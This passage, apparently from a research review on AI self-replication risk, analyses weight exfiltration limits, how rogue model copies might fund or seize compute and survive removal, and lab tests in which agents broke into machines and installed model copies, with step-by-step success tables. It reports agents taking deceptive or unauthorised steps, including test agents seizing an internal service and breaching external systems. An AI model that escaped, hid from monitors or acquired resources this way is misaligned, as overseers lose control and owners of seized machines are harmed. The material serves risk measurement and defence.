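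Conventional worms are much smaller than model weights. Slammer, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single 404-byte packet, according to CAIDA (2003), an internet research group. Two other worms of the period, Code Red and Nimda, were about 4 and 60 kilobytes. Slammer's packet would cross the same office connection in about 32 microseconds, and the Qwen weights are roughly 300 million times its size. A limit on traffic volume could not have stopped Slammer without stopping all other traffic, but such a limit is feasible for model weights. RAND lists the size of weights among the things that make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

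The same division gives the traffic limit a company would need to make any transfer last at least ten days, the median time organisations take to notice an intruder. For the 119 gigabytes of Qwen weights, the company would have to keep unexplained outgoing traffic below 1.1 megabits per second. Larger models are easier to protect in this respect, since a limit of 18.5 megabits per second would be enough for a two-terabyte model.

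However, a company cannot apply such a low limit to all its traffic because an inference server has to send responses, as *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) points out. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would receive 300 gigabytes a day, an average of 28 megabits per second. That exceeds the limit for the two-terabyte model even without images or audio. The total number of bytes leaving the company is therefore a poor metric. Counting only the bytes that match no permitted purpose is much better, but the company has to know what its permitted traffic looks like.

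### How compression changes the figure

A model's size in bytes is its number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers often train with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to fewer bits, a process called quantisation, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. The table applies the formula to the 122 billion weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It also lists the memory needed to run each version, according to the guide *Qwen3.5* by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models.

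| Bits per weight | Size by the formula | Memory needed (Unsloth) | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 244 GB | 245 GB | 5.4 hours | 195 seconds |
| 8 | 122 GB | 132 GB | 2.7 hours | 98 seconds |
| 4 | 61 GB | 70 GB | 1.4 hours | 49 seconds |
| 3 | 46 GB | 60 GB | 1.0 hour | 37 seconds |

Unsloth's figures are higher partly because its versions keep the most important layers at 8 or 16 bits. The times come from the formula, so real files would take somewhat longer.

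Rounding the weights only slightly reduces the model's ability. NVIDIA (2026) published a 4-bit version of this model and compared it with the 8-bit version on five tests. The score fell from 87.4 to 86.8 on graduate-level science questions and from 42.2 to 41.8 on scientific programming. It rose slightly on a test of recall from long documents. A thief, or an agent, could therefore move half as many bytes and get a model that performs nearly as well.

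This makes it harder to interpret the share of the weights that has left. If a company stores the 8-bit version and 61 gigabytes leave, its counter shows 50%. That could be half of a model, which is useless, or a complete 4-bit copy. Brown and colleagues found that the weights can be compressed much further if the recipient repairs them with additional training. They compressed a small model with 1.5 billion weights to one-sixteenth of its original 16-bit size, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. If the same held for the Qwen model, about 15 gigabytes, or 12.5% of the 8-bit files, would be enough. Their evidence that larger models compress even better comes mostly from measuring errors in the weights, which is weaker evidence than testing the recovered model.

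Compression also shortens the time available for detection. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance *p* of noticing a transfer each day, so a transfer lasting *T* days finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 5%, a 60-day transfer finishes unnoticed about 5% of the time. Compressing the files to one-sixteenth of their size shortens the transfer to less than four days and raises that probability to about 82%. A threshold for the share should therefore be calculated from the smallest version that could be turned back into a working model. Nobody knows exactly how small that is, and the figure will probably fall as methods improve.

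### What companies monitor

Despite these complications, exfiltration is among the easiest quantities to measure inside a company. The company knows which files hold the weights, how large they are, where they are stored and who may move them. There is no comparable inventory of an agent's intentions or of the machines on the internet that it might break into. The company can also test its counters by sending harmless files of the same size. RAND adds that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to all its weights, so a company can put the weights behind interfaces that allow inference but resist copying.

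The closest thing to a common standard is RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, mentions 38 ways of attacking weights and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but this was an outsider's guess, and the laboratories do not publish their levels. The scale ranks defences by the attacker they can withstand, so it does not provide a number of bytes at which anyone should act.

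Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has applied to its stronger models since May 2025. When Anthropic introduced the standard, it explained that limits on outgoing traffic make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because security systems can detect and block unusual bandwidth use. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected exfiltration very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The February 2026 report lists ten controls, including the traffic limits, a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights, restrictions on where cloud systems can store weights, and central monitoring for anomalies. The list does not give the rate at which a traffic limit applies. The August edition withholds caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six. There are good security reasons for withholding these details, but without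 them an outsider cannot check how long a full transfer would take.

ASL-3 aims to protect weights against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states with novel methods of attack. It defines sophisticated insiders as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. A capable AI agent working inside the company may have much the same access. Anthropic relies partly on other defences against such agents, including monitoring what its models do and write.

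Anthropic's February report contains one condition that resembles a threshold. The company would reconsider its risk assessment if it found a model not much more capable than Opus 4.6 could exfiltrate weights, or other data of similar size and protection. This condition tests capability against real defences, so it is more informative than a test in which the weights are stored unprotected in the agent's folder. However, it doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets or how often it must succeed.

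### Closed and open weights

All of this applies only to closed models. According to NVIDIA's *qwen / qwen3.5-122b-a10b* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B became available on the public website Hugging Face on 24 February 2026, under a licence that lets anyone use and share it. Its weights have been outside its developer's control since then, and no later measurement can change that. NVIDIA's 4-bit version alone had 393,319 downloads in one month. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because securing particular copies no longer has any value.

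The developer of a closed model can set a threshold at the company's boundary and respond to a breach while part of the weights is still inside. With an open-weight model, the developer can act on a threshold only before release, so the threshold has to rest on tests of what the model can do. Anthropic argued in July 2026 for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Anthropic competes with developers of open-weight models and has an interest in how they are regulated, but the reasoning holds regardless on this point, because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. After release, it is only possible to measure whether copies find machines, keep running and spread.

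### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A system can cross the self-replication red line without any exfiltration. An agent built on Qwen can download the public weights, and a closed model can copy itself inside the company that runs it. Anthropic considers a case in which Claude launches a lasting, unmonitored instance of itself on the company's own processors. This would be a breach under the Beijing scientists' wording, because no human approved the copy. A counter that measures data leaving the company would not detect it, so the company would have to notice the missing computing power. Anthropic considers that fairly plausible because processors are so valuable, but rates it as only a weak safeguard.

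Exfiltration alone does not prove that an AI system has crossed the red line. In 2023 people leaked the full weights of Meta's model, but no AI system had copied itself. An agent may also move weights without getting the copy to run. In Palisade's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the Qwen weights reached the target machine 32 times, but only 6 of the copies answered requests. A copy that runs may not last. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an exfiltrated Claude would shut down because of technical errors or lack of money. It even suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. That judgement was about Opus 4.6 and may not hold for later models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of what Mythos 5 had done in security tests.

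Exfiltration is necessary in a narrower case, when an exact copy of a closed model runs outside its developer's control. In that case, detecting the transfer gives a useful early warning, because it happens before the first outside copy runs and the company can stop it partway. A completed transfer is also a reason to act even if no copy is running yet, since whoever holds the files can later start as many copies as their hardware can run.

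## Resource acquisition and persistence

Stolen weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running them costs money every hour. A copy outside its developer's control therefore needs a steady supply of machine time, and it keeps running only if nobody switches it off. People often discuss these two conditions together as an AI "surviving in the wild", but they are separate quantities. A copy can lose its server even if it has plenty of money, or stop because it can't pay for one even though nobody is looking for it.

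### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio is what a copy obtains per hour, in money or machine time, divided by what it costs to run for that hour. At a ratio of one, the copy breaks even. Below one it needs savings or a sponsor, and above one it has a surplus that could pay for more copies. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the same break-even point to define an agent that funds itself. The costs they count are inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the work wasted on failures and retries.

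The largest cost for a copy that carries its own weights is probably renting graphics processors. Air and colleagues priced one A100, which is enough for Qwen3.6-27B, and the two H100s that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs. Reported earnings are rare. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. The table compares that income with the two rents and shows how long $5,000 of savings would last a copy with no income.

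| Hardware | Rent per hour | Rent per week | Coverage ratio at $200 a week | Time that $5,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $1–2 | $168–336 | 0.60–1.19 | 15–30 weeks |
| Two H100s | $5–8 | $840–1,344 | 0.15–0.24 | 4–6 weeks |

With the same income, a copy could make a small profit on the cheapest hardware or cover about a seventh of its rent on the most expensive. A coverage ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the hardware and its price are stated. The $200 is also a weak basis for predicting what replicators would earn, because it comes from one agent in one week, and a thousand copies writing similar posts would compete for the same readers.

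A copy with a ratio below one can keep running until its savings run out, and its savings divided by its hourly loss gives the number of hours it has left. If the blogging agent rented an A100 at $2 an hour, it would lose $136 a week, and $5,000 would keep it running for about 37 weeks. A replicator that starts with stolen or donated money could therefore copy itself many times without earning anything, so a test that measures only income would miss it.

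Failed work can greatly lower the ratio. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard. At that rate, an agent pays for 40 attempts for each one that earns money. If each attempt took five hours on a single A100, renting the GPU alone would cost $200–400 per accepted job. Some freelance jobs pay more than that, but a client who had received a few unusable drafts might not hire the agent again. The 2.5% figure dates from 2025, and agents have improved since.

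In a more direct test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access and $5,000, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It earned nothing in any of four runs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). That is a coverage ratio of zero, but the sample is small. Even if half of all runs earned something, four in a row would earn nothing about 6% of the time. Four days is also a short time to start a business. Still, the result fits a wider pattern in which agents do well on tasks with quick, clear feedback and badly on open-ended work. In another experiment that 80,000 Hours describes, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

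Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. RepliBench, a set of replication tests, measures an agent's ability to obtain resources but not whether the agent would break even. To measure the coverage ratio, testers would have to let an agent trade with real customers for weeks and record every expense, including the inference they normally provide for free.

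A model's size matters as much as its skill. Two terabytes of weights, the low end of what Anthropic's "multi-terabyte" could mean, would fill the memory of at least 25 H100s. At Palisade's prices, those would rent for roughly $63–100 an hour, or $550,000–880,000 a year. An escaped frontier model would have to earn about 50 times as much as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to keep running. It might be able to, since it is also more capable, but writing blog posts would not bring in enough money.

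### Seized machines

Palisade's agents broke into their new machines instead of renting them. A copy on a seized machine pays almost nothing because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. The machine time still counts as something the copy has obtained, so its coverage ratio is at least one even before it has earned any money. If it seizes two suitable servers and needs only one, the ratio is two, and the spare server can hold another copy.

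The drawback of seizing machines is a higher risk of removal. A rental company has little reason to evict a customer who pays on time, whereas the owner of a seized A100 loses $24–48 worth of computing a day and may notice that other jobs have slowed down. Owners can also remove a copy without looking for it, for example by reinstalling the operating system.

An AI copy running on seized hardware would use roughly $350–700 worth of A100 time, on average, before being removed. This estimate assumes that the chance of removal is the same every day and that half of all copies are gone after ten days, the median time organisations take to detect an intruder. The average copy would then last about 14 days. Copies might be removed sooner, because a language model keeps an expensive processor busy and is easier to notice than most intruders. They might also last longer, because organisations may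 not remove an intruder as soon as they detect it.

Criminals already use AI agents to hijack computing resources. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptocurrency-mining operation. A replicator could also mine cryptocurrency on machines too small to hold its weights, earning money it could spend anywhere while someone else pays for the electricity. Counting only suitable GPU servers would therefore underestimate the resources available to it.

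### From one copy to a large population

METR described how such copies could multiply in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit it with defining agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR examined the steps from the first rogue agents to a large population and found no decisive barrier. This finding is weaker than a forecast, because several obstacles can together make an outcome unlikely even if none is decisive.

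Resources become harder to acquire as the number of copies grows. If 10,000 copies each rented one A100, their combined rent would be $88–175 million a year. A large criminal business could earn that much, but hardly without attracting attention. More copies must also buy, rent or seize more processors, which leaves more traces with sellers, banks and owners.

The supply of hardware also limits growth. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable graphics processors. Legitimate AI companies have far more processors than rogue agents could easily obtain, so a rogue population would probably fall behind in developing better models. Limited hardware is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would outcompete the companies, but a less convincing reason to doubt that they could exist at all, because suitable processors are scattered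 around the world and nobody keeps a full register of them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries might enforce agreements on AI, finds that preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition remains feasible even as dangerous work comes to need less computing power, but that detecting hidden computing capacity becomes intractable as facilities get smaller. The study covers only specialised AI processors, which leaves out older and general-purpose chips without built-in security.

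The other main objection is that many banks, cloud companies and freelance platforms ask for a passport, which an AI agent doesn't have. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes strong identity checks on these services to keep rogue systems from accumulating resources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists passing identity verification, setting up lasting deployments and getting past realistic security among the few gaps that still separated AI systems from autonomous replication.

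Cryptocurrency weakens the barrier posed by identity checks because anyone with the key to a wallet controls the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) calls acquiring cryptocurrency "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources, but that is true only where sellers accept it. Qu and colleagues report that some services sell access to language models for cryptocurrency and that cloud companies are beginning to accept it too. They also note that an agent with money in its wallet can still depend on one account tied to a verified identity. If the provider closes that account, the agent loses the service even if it can still pay.

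Hardware has become less of an obstacle since METR wrote its analysis. In Palisade's 2026 tests, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in a third of the runs it did not refuse, and a model of that size fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Agents that take over poorly protected machines, as Palisade's did, also avoid rent and identity checks. The evidence that agents can earn enough to pay for their own compute is still weak. For now, a replicator would more plausibly run on stolen compute than on compute it paid for, and how quickly its copies were removed would matter more than how much it earned.

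### Survival time and removal rate

A copy's survival time is how long it runs before somebody shuts it down or it fails. The removal rate is the chance per unit of time that a running copy stops for either reason. The half-life is the time it takes for half of a group of copies to stop, not counting any new copies they make.

Suppose 1,000 copies are running and each has a 10% chance of removal every day. After one day 900 are left, then 810, then 729. About 480 remain after a week and 42 after a month. Adding up the copies running on each day (1,000 + 900 + 810 and so on) gives 10,000 copy-days. That is an average of ten days per copy, or one divided by the daily removal rate of 0.1.

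If copies are removed continuously at a constant rate *μ*, the share still running after time *t* is e^(−*μt*), the average lifetime is 1/*μ*, and the half-life is about 0.69/*μ*. A removal rate of 10% a day gives a half-life of about seven days. The half-life is shorter than the average lifetime because a few long-lived copies pull the average up.

Real removal rates are rarely the same for every copy. Suppose 900 copies are on well-run servers, with a removal rate of 20% a day, and 100 are on forgotten servers, with a rate of 1% a day. The average lifetime is 14.5 days, but more than half of the copies are gone within four days. After a month about 75 remain, nearly all of them on the forgotten servers. A red line for persistence should therefore use the share of copies still running after a stated period, such as 30 days, alongside the average.

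Long lifetimes are difficult to measure in short experiments. Palisade ended its longest chain after three hops, while the last copy was still working, so the experiment did not show how long the copies would have lasted. Testers can get more information by counting removals per copy-day. For example, if they watched 20 copies for five days and none disappeared, they would have 100 copy-days without a removal. If the removal rate was constant, they could then say with 95% confidence that it was below about 3% a day and that the average lifetime was at least 33 days. This result would apply only to the conditions of the test, the most important being whether anybody was looking for the copies.

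Qu and colleagues say that a line of agents persists when its members start new copies faster than defenders take them down. The line can therefore persist even if each copy is short-lived, as long as the copies replicate quickly enough.

### Surviving neglect

The best long-term measurement of survival comes from conventional malware. Conficker was a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. It joined them into a botnet, a network of infected machines controlled by an attacker. Each machine contacted a changing list of internet domains every day for instructions. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers began to register or block those domains, which cut most of the machines off from the attackers. This also let the defenders record which machines were still trying to connect, a technique known as sinkholing.

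This disabled the botnet but left the infections in place. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, acknowledged in its *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) that the containment effort had not eradicated the worm. The number of infections kept rising for well over a year. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) tracked the worm through sinkhole records until September 2014 and found that infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010. By then the worm had probably run out of vulnerable machines. Six years after the takedown, nearly a million machines were still infected.

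After its peak, the botnet shrank by a nearly constant percentage each week. Across 62 countries, the median rate was 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, and annual rates ranged from 23% to more than 50%. At the median rate, the half-life was 77 weeks and the average lifetime, calculated as one divided by the weekly rate, was 111 weeks, a little over two years. The botnet shrank more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, so many infections may have ended only when the owner bought a new machine.

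These figures describe the net decline, which is removals minus new infections. Conficker was still spreading during those years, and some companies had serious trouble with reinfection. The true removal rate was therefore higher than 0.9% a week, and a typical uninterrupted infection lasted less than 111 weeks.

Even counting the machines was difficult, because the sinkhole recorded internet addresses and one computer can have many of them over time. In Germany a home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while one in the Netherlands could keep the same address for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted distinct addresses per hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but this matters little for the rate of decline if the share it misses stays about the same. Anyone counting AI replicators by their network addresses would have the same problem.

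Several countries ran national campaigns in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found that these campaigns had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker infections declined. Few countries had such campaigns, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. One possible reason for the lack of effect is that providers thought Conficker was harmless once the attackers had lost control of it. The providers may have been wrong, because about 15% of the machines infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also had Conficker, based on a count of shared addresses.

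Conficker lasted mainly because nobody cared enough to remove it. A copy of a language model would be less likely to last on the same machines because it needs gigabytes of memory and a powerful processor, which someone pays for by the hour or expects to use. A removal rate as low as Conficker's is plausible only for a copy that sits idle on hardware its owner has forgotten, and an idle copy doesn't earn money or spread until it starts working again.

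### Surviving an active search

An unnoticed copy can last for years by doing very little, but once investigators are looking for it, it must be able to hide its traces or move faster than they can follow. A removal rate should therefore always come with a description of the defender's effort. The best evidence on what happens when defenders actively search comes from inside AI companies.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It centers on "rogue deployments", which are sets of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or make one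 robust enough to withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down.

A rogue deployment need not involve replication, because the agents may use models the company is already running, without moving weights or starting a new copy. The finding is still relevant to resources and persistence. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could take roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for, and that a small unnoticed foothold could run about one copy of an existing frontier model. The foothold's coverage ratio would be about one, because the company would pay the bill, but it would have little left over for growth.

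The motive METR found for acquiring resources was also modest. Agents often took deceptive or unauthorised steps to complete hard tasks, and extra computing power can help complete such tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain power in the long term.

METR placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to play the part of a misaligned model. He estimated that a model acting enough to achieve anything meaningful would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. If this means an average lifetime of three days to three weeks, the removal rate would be about 5% to 33% a day. But this is one expert's estimate about one company, and nobody has tracked a group of real rogue deployments to see how long they last.

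Persistence is difficult in this setting because every action carries some risk. A rogue agent would have to maintain its access, prepare backups and coordinate with them, while keeping cloud logs, billing records and network data consistent. If each step had a 95% chance of avoiding a noticeable mistake, an agent would get through 20 steps about 36% of the time and 50 steps about 8% of the time. The agents' judgement was also poor. When METR tested whether Anthropic's best internal models could tell effective plans for defeating its monitoring from ineffective ones, the models scored close to chance.

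An AI copy has to trade off acquiring resources against persisting, because it must act to earn money or find machines, and each action gives investigators another chance to notice it. A test would overestimate both abilities if it measured income in an environment with no defenders and survival in a copy that does nothing.

An incident at OpenAI a few months later showed how much depends on whether people act on an alert. In June 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised control of an internal software service. OpenAI's published timeline dates the start of their foothold to 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but staff investigated and decided the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found the full extent of the intrusion and took the service offline that day, nine days after the foothold began and eight days after the first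 alert.

In a second episode, which began on 8 July, agents reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and took its first containment measures the next day. By then most of the activity had ended by itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that it wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July.

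Neither episode involved self-replication, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to keep themselves running. Both episodes still fit METR's earlier conclusion. The agents persisted for more than a week with little effort while nobody was dealing with them, and responders removed them or began to contain them within about a day of taking the problem seriously. The episodes also show that even a good ability to shut agents down has little value until someone uses it.

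In the same report as its reassuring finding, METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. It plans to repeat the assessment about every six months. Later assessments could show whether the removal rate under active search is falling, provided METR keeps the defenders' effort comparable across rounds.

The finding is also limited to places where one organisation controls all the machines. OpenAI could take its own service offline in an afternoon, but it could not do the same to a stranger's server. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* considers shutdown relatively straightforward while AI systems remain in data centres, and much more difficult once they have spread to personal computers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly says that no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere once a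 self-sustaining population of agents is loose. As of October 2026, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classed a full escape of this kind as hypothetical, so there are no lifetimes to measure. Defenders outside a company would need the cooperation of many owners, some of whom would be as slow to act as the owners of machines infected by Conficker were, so a removal rate measured inside one company would probably overestimate the rate outside it.

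## Tests of replication, from single skills to full chains

Nobody has yet reported an AI replicator spreading outside a test, so the evidence on whether one could comes from laboratories. Early tests measured the necessary skills one at a time. In 2026 three groups had agents combine these skills to take over a machine, install a model there and move on to the next. Palisade published its experiment in May. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues followed in June with *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which describes a worm that spread through a simulated company network. Anthropic published its study of cheap household devices in October.

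### Skills tested one at a time

RepliBench, which AISI released in April 2025, divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI said that a replicating agent might be anything from a persistent spam bot to a source of costly cyberattacks. AISI wanted to detect the ability early because the damage could be hard to reverse.

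The institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating, although they succeeded on many of the components and were improving quickly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when given the hardest version of each. The models were weakest at passing cloud companies' identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

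Those scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so they can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt. A 6.7% chance of success per attempt gives a pass@10 of 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could therefore have failed more than nine attempts in ten at some of the skills it "passed". That hardly matters for a skill like installing software, where an agent can fail nine times and still succeed on the tenth. But an agent that keeps failing an identity check will probably lose its account long before its tenth attempt.

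Air and colleagues report that AISI's average success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This shows how fast the component skills improved, but the chance of a complete replication is hard to infer from that average. Suppose an agent needs four skills, gets one attempt at each, and succeeds or fails at each independently. If it has a 60% chance at every skill, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If it is certain of two skills and has a 20% chance at each of the others, the average is still 60%, but it completes all four only 4% of the time. If it cannot do one of them at all, it never completes all four.

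### Where full attempts break down

Palisade's test avoids this problem because the agent has to complete the whole sequence in one run. Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. Four cover the break-in, from finding the target's web application to gaining full control of the machine, and the other four cover the installation, from finding the model's files to getting an answer from the copy. For the open-weight models, the researchers split the work between two agents, because one agent would have run out of context, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The first agent broke in and then had to start the second to install the copy, a handover that adds a ninth step with its own failure rate.

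The table covers the 47 runs in which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did not refuse. Each rate is the share of runs that passed a step, out of those that passed the previous step.

| Step | Runs that passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target's web application | 45 of 47 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 of 45 | 76% |
| Logged in to the machine | 31 of 34 | 91% |
| Gained full control of it | 30 of 31 | 97% |
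| Started the second agent | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Found the model's files | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Copied the weights | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Started inference | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 9 of 9 | 100% |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.96 × 0.76 × 0.91 × 0.97 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 1 × 1, or about 0.19, which is the overall success rate of 19%. The largest drop is at the handover, where half of the agents that had full control of the target never started the agent that was supposed to do the copying. If the handover had always worked and the other rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have doubled to 38%. Perfect copying of the weights would have raised it only to about 26%.

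Only one model, in one set-up, had this weak point. Qwen3.6-27B managed the handover in 27 of 28 runs and lost most of its runs at other steps, when looking for login details and when starting inference. The Claude and GPT models had enough context to do everything with a single agent, so they had no handover. For each model, the next table gives the share of runs without a refusal that reached each of four milestones.

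| Model | Full control of the target | Weights copied | Inference started | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 26% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 81% | 33% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% | 33% |

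The rise in success from Opus 4's 6% to Opus 4.6's 81% came entirely from the installation step. All six Claude and GPT models took control of the target in more than 90% of runs, so a test that stopped at the break-in would have ranked Opus 4 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started a server, but fewer than a quarter of those servers responded. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 copied the weights in a combined 42 runs but never produced a working copy.

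Air and colleagues report that most failures after the handover came from full context windows or transfers that timed out "rather than capability limits". Either problem would also stop an unsupervised replicator, so a measured rate should count these runs as failures. But a somewhat better harness could fix both problems without changing the weights, so the 19% is a poor guide to what the same model might do next year.

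Guan and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their worm ran on an unnamed open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough for a single A100. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into a network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The agents correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of attempts to exploit one succeeded. When an exploit failed, the agent had usually picked a suitable method but written faulty code. Once the worm controlled a machine, it installed itself 88% of the time.

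Breaking in was harder than in Palisade's test because the machines were more varied, but the researchers supplied tools that made installation easier. Without such tools, the agents kept making errors when they set up the software they needed. The researchers therefore wrote programs that package the worm's code, install its dependencies and launch the new instance, leaving the model to deal with whatever went wrong. The copies still count as replicators, because the tools travel with the worm and no human has to supply them again for the next generation. But the 88% figure measures the model and the tools together, not the model's own skill at installation.

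On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines in a run and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. That is well above the 44% success rate of a single attempt, because when one copy failed to take over a machine, others tried again. If every machine had been equally difficult, five attempts on each would have given the worm control of about 94% of them. After a week, it still had not taken control of about 30% of the machines. Those machines were probably too difficult for the model, and more attempts of the same kind might not have helped much.

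Anthropic tested the installation step separately on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion weights got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, lists a small Nvidia board, a Mac and a gaming graphics card among them. The result answers an old objection to AI worms, that a fixed installation script breaks on most machines because each is set up differently. However, the figure is the number of hardware types on which the model succeeded, not the share of attempts that worked.

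### What arrives on the new machine

Comparing these results requires knowing what each test counted as a copy. In Palisade's test, the Claude and GPT models installed Qwen's weights, not their own. In Anthropic's hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B also installed a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to 华尔街见闻.

The same is true of Anthropic's longest test, in which GLM-5.2 spread through eight simulated Android devices. The model it installed on them had 8 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.2. The test shows that a strong agent can spread a weak model through a network. It is much weaker evidence that the installed model could keep spreading without GLM-5.2. In the same study, models of up to 30 billion weights could not complete the sequence.

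In Guan's experiment, most of the copies contained no model. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have a graphics processor, and a copy on any other machine was designed to send its inference requests to one of those five. The worm could therefore have put a working copy of its model on five machines at most. In the main runs it did not do even that, because the researchers served all inference from a shared pool so that they could run several networks at once on their 30 processors. The 20.4 machines reached ran the worm's harness but relied on a model running on hardware the researchers maintained.

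To fill this gap, Guan and colleagues ran a separate test on machines with their own graphics processors. The worm had to install the model, start inference and launch a new instance, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. If the worm had controlled all five machines with graphics processors and tried once on each, at the measured rate it would have had three or four working copies on average among its twenty or so infected machines.

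A network of that kind could still be hard to stop, because the three or four machines could do the reasoning for all the others, and Guan's worm redirects requests when one of them disappears. But only a few machines would matter to defenders, and they could not work out how many from a count of infected machines. The shared pool also made the spread look faster than it would be in reality. As the researchers acknowledge, a worm that started with one processor might have had to wait for that processor.

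Guan and colleagues counted replications more carefully than most. The worm could rewrite its own code, so they did not rely on its logs alone. A separate system examined each machine for signs that the worm was running there, and the published figures include only cases where the logs and the examination agreed. Any official test of replication would need a similar check, because a faulty or deceptive agent could falsely report success.

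### Whether copies can repeat the process

Palisade tested whether the copies could replicate in turn, over three hops. After a successful run, the researchers saved the new machine exactly as the agent had left it, started an agent there and pointed it at a new target with a different weakness. The overall success rate of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6%, although the underlying counts show that the copies did not get worse at everything.

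| | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a refusal | 47 | 114 | 94 |
| Runs that gained full control of the target | 30 (64%) | 107 (94%) | 90 (96%) |
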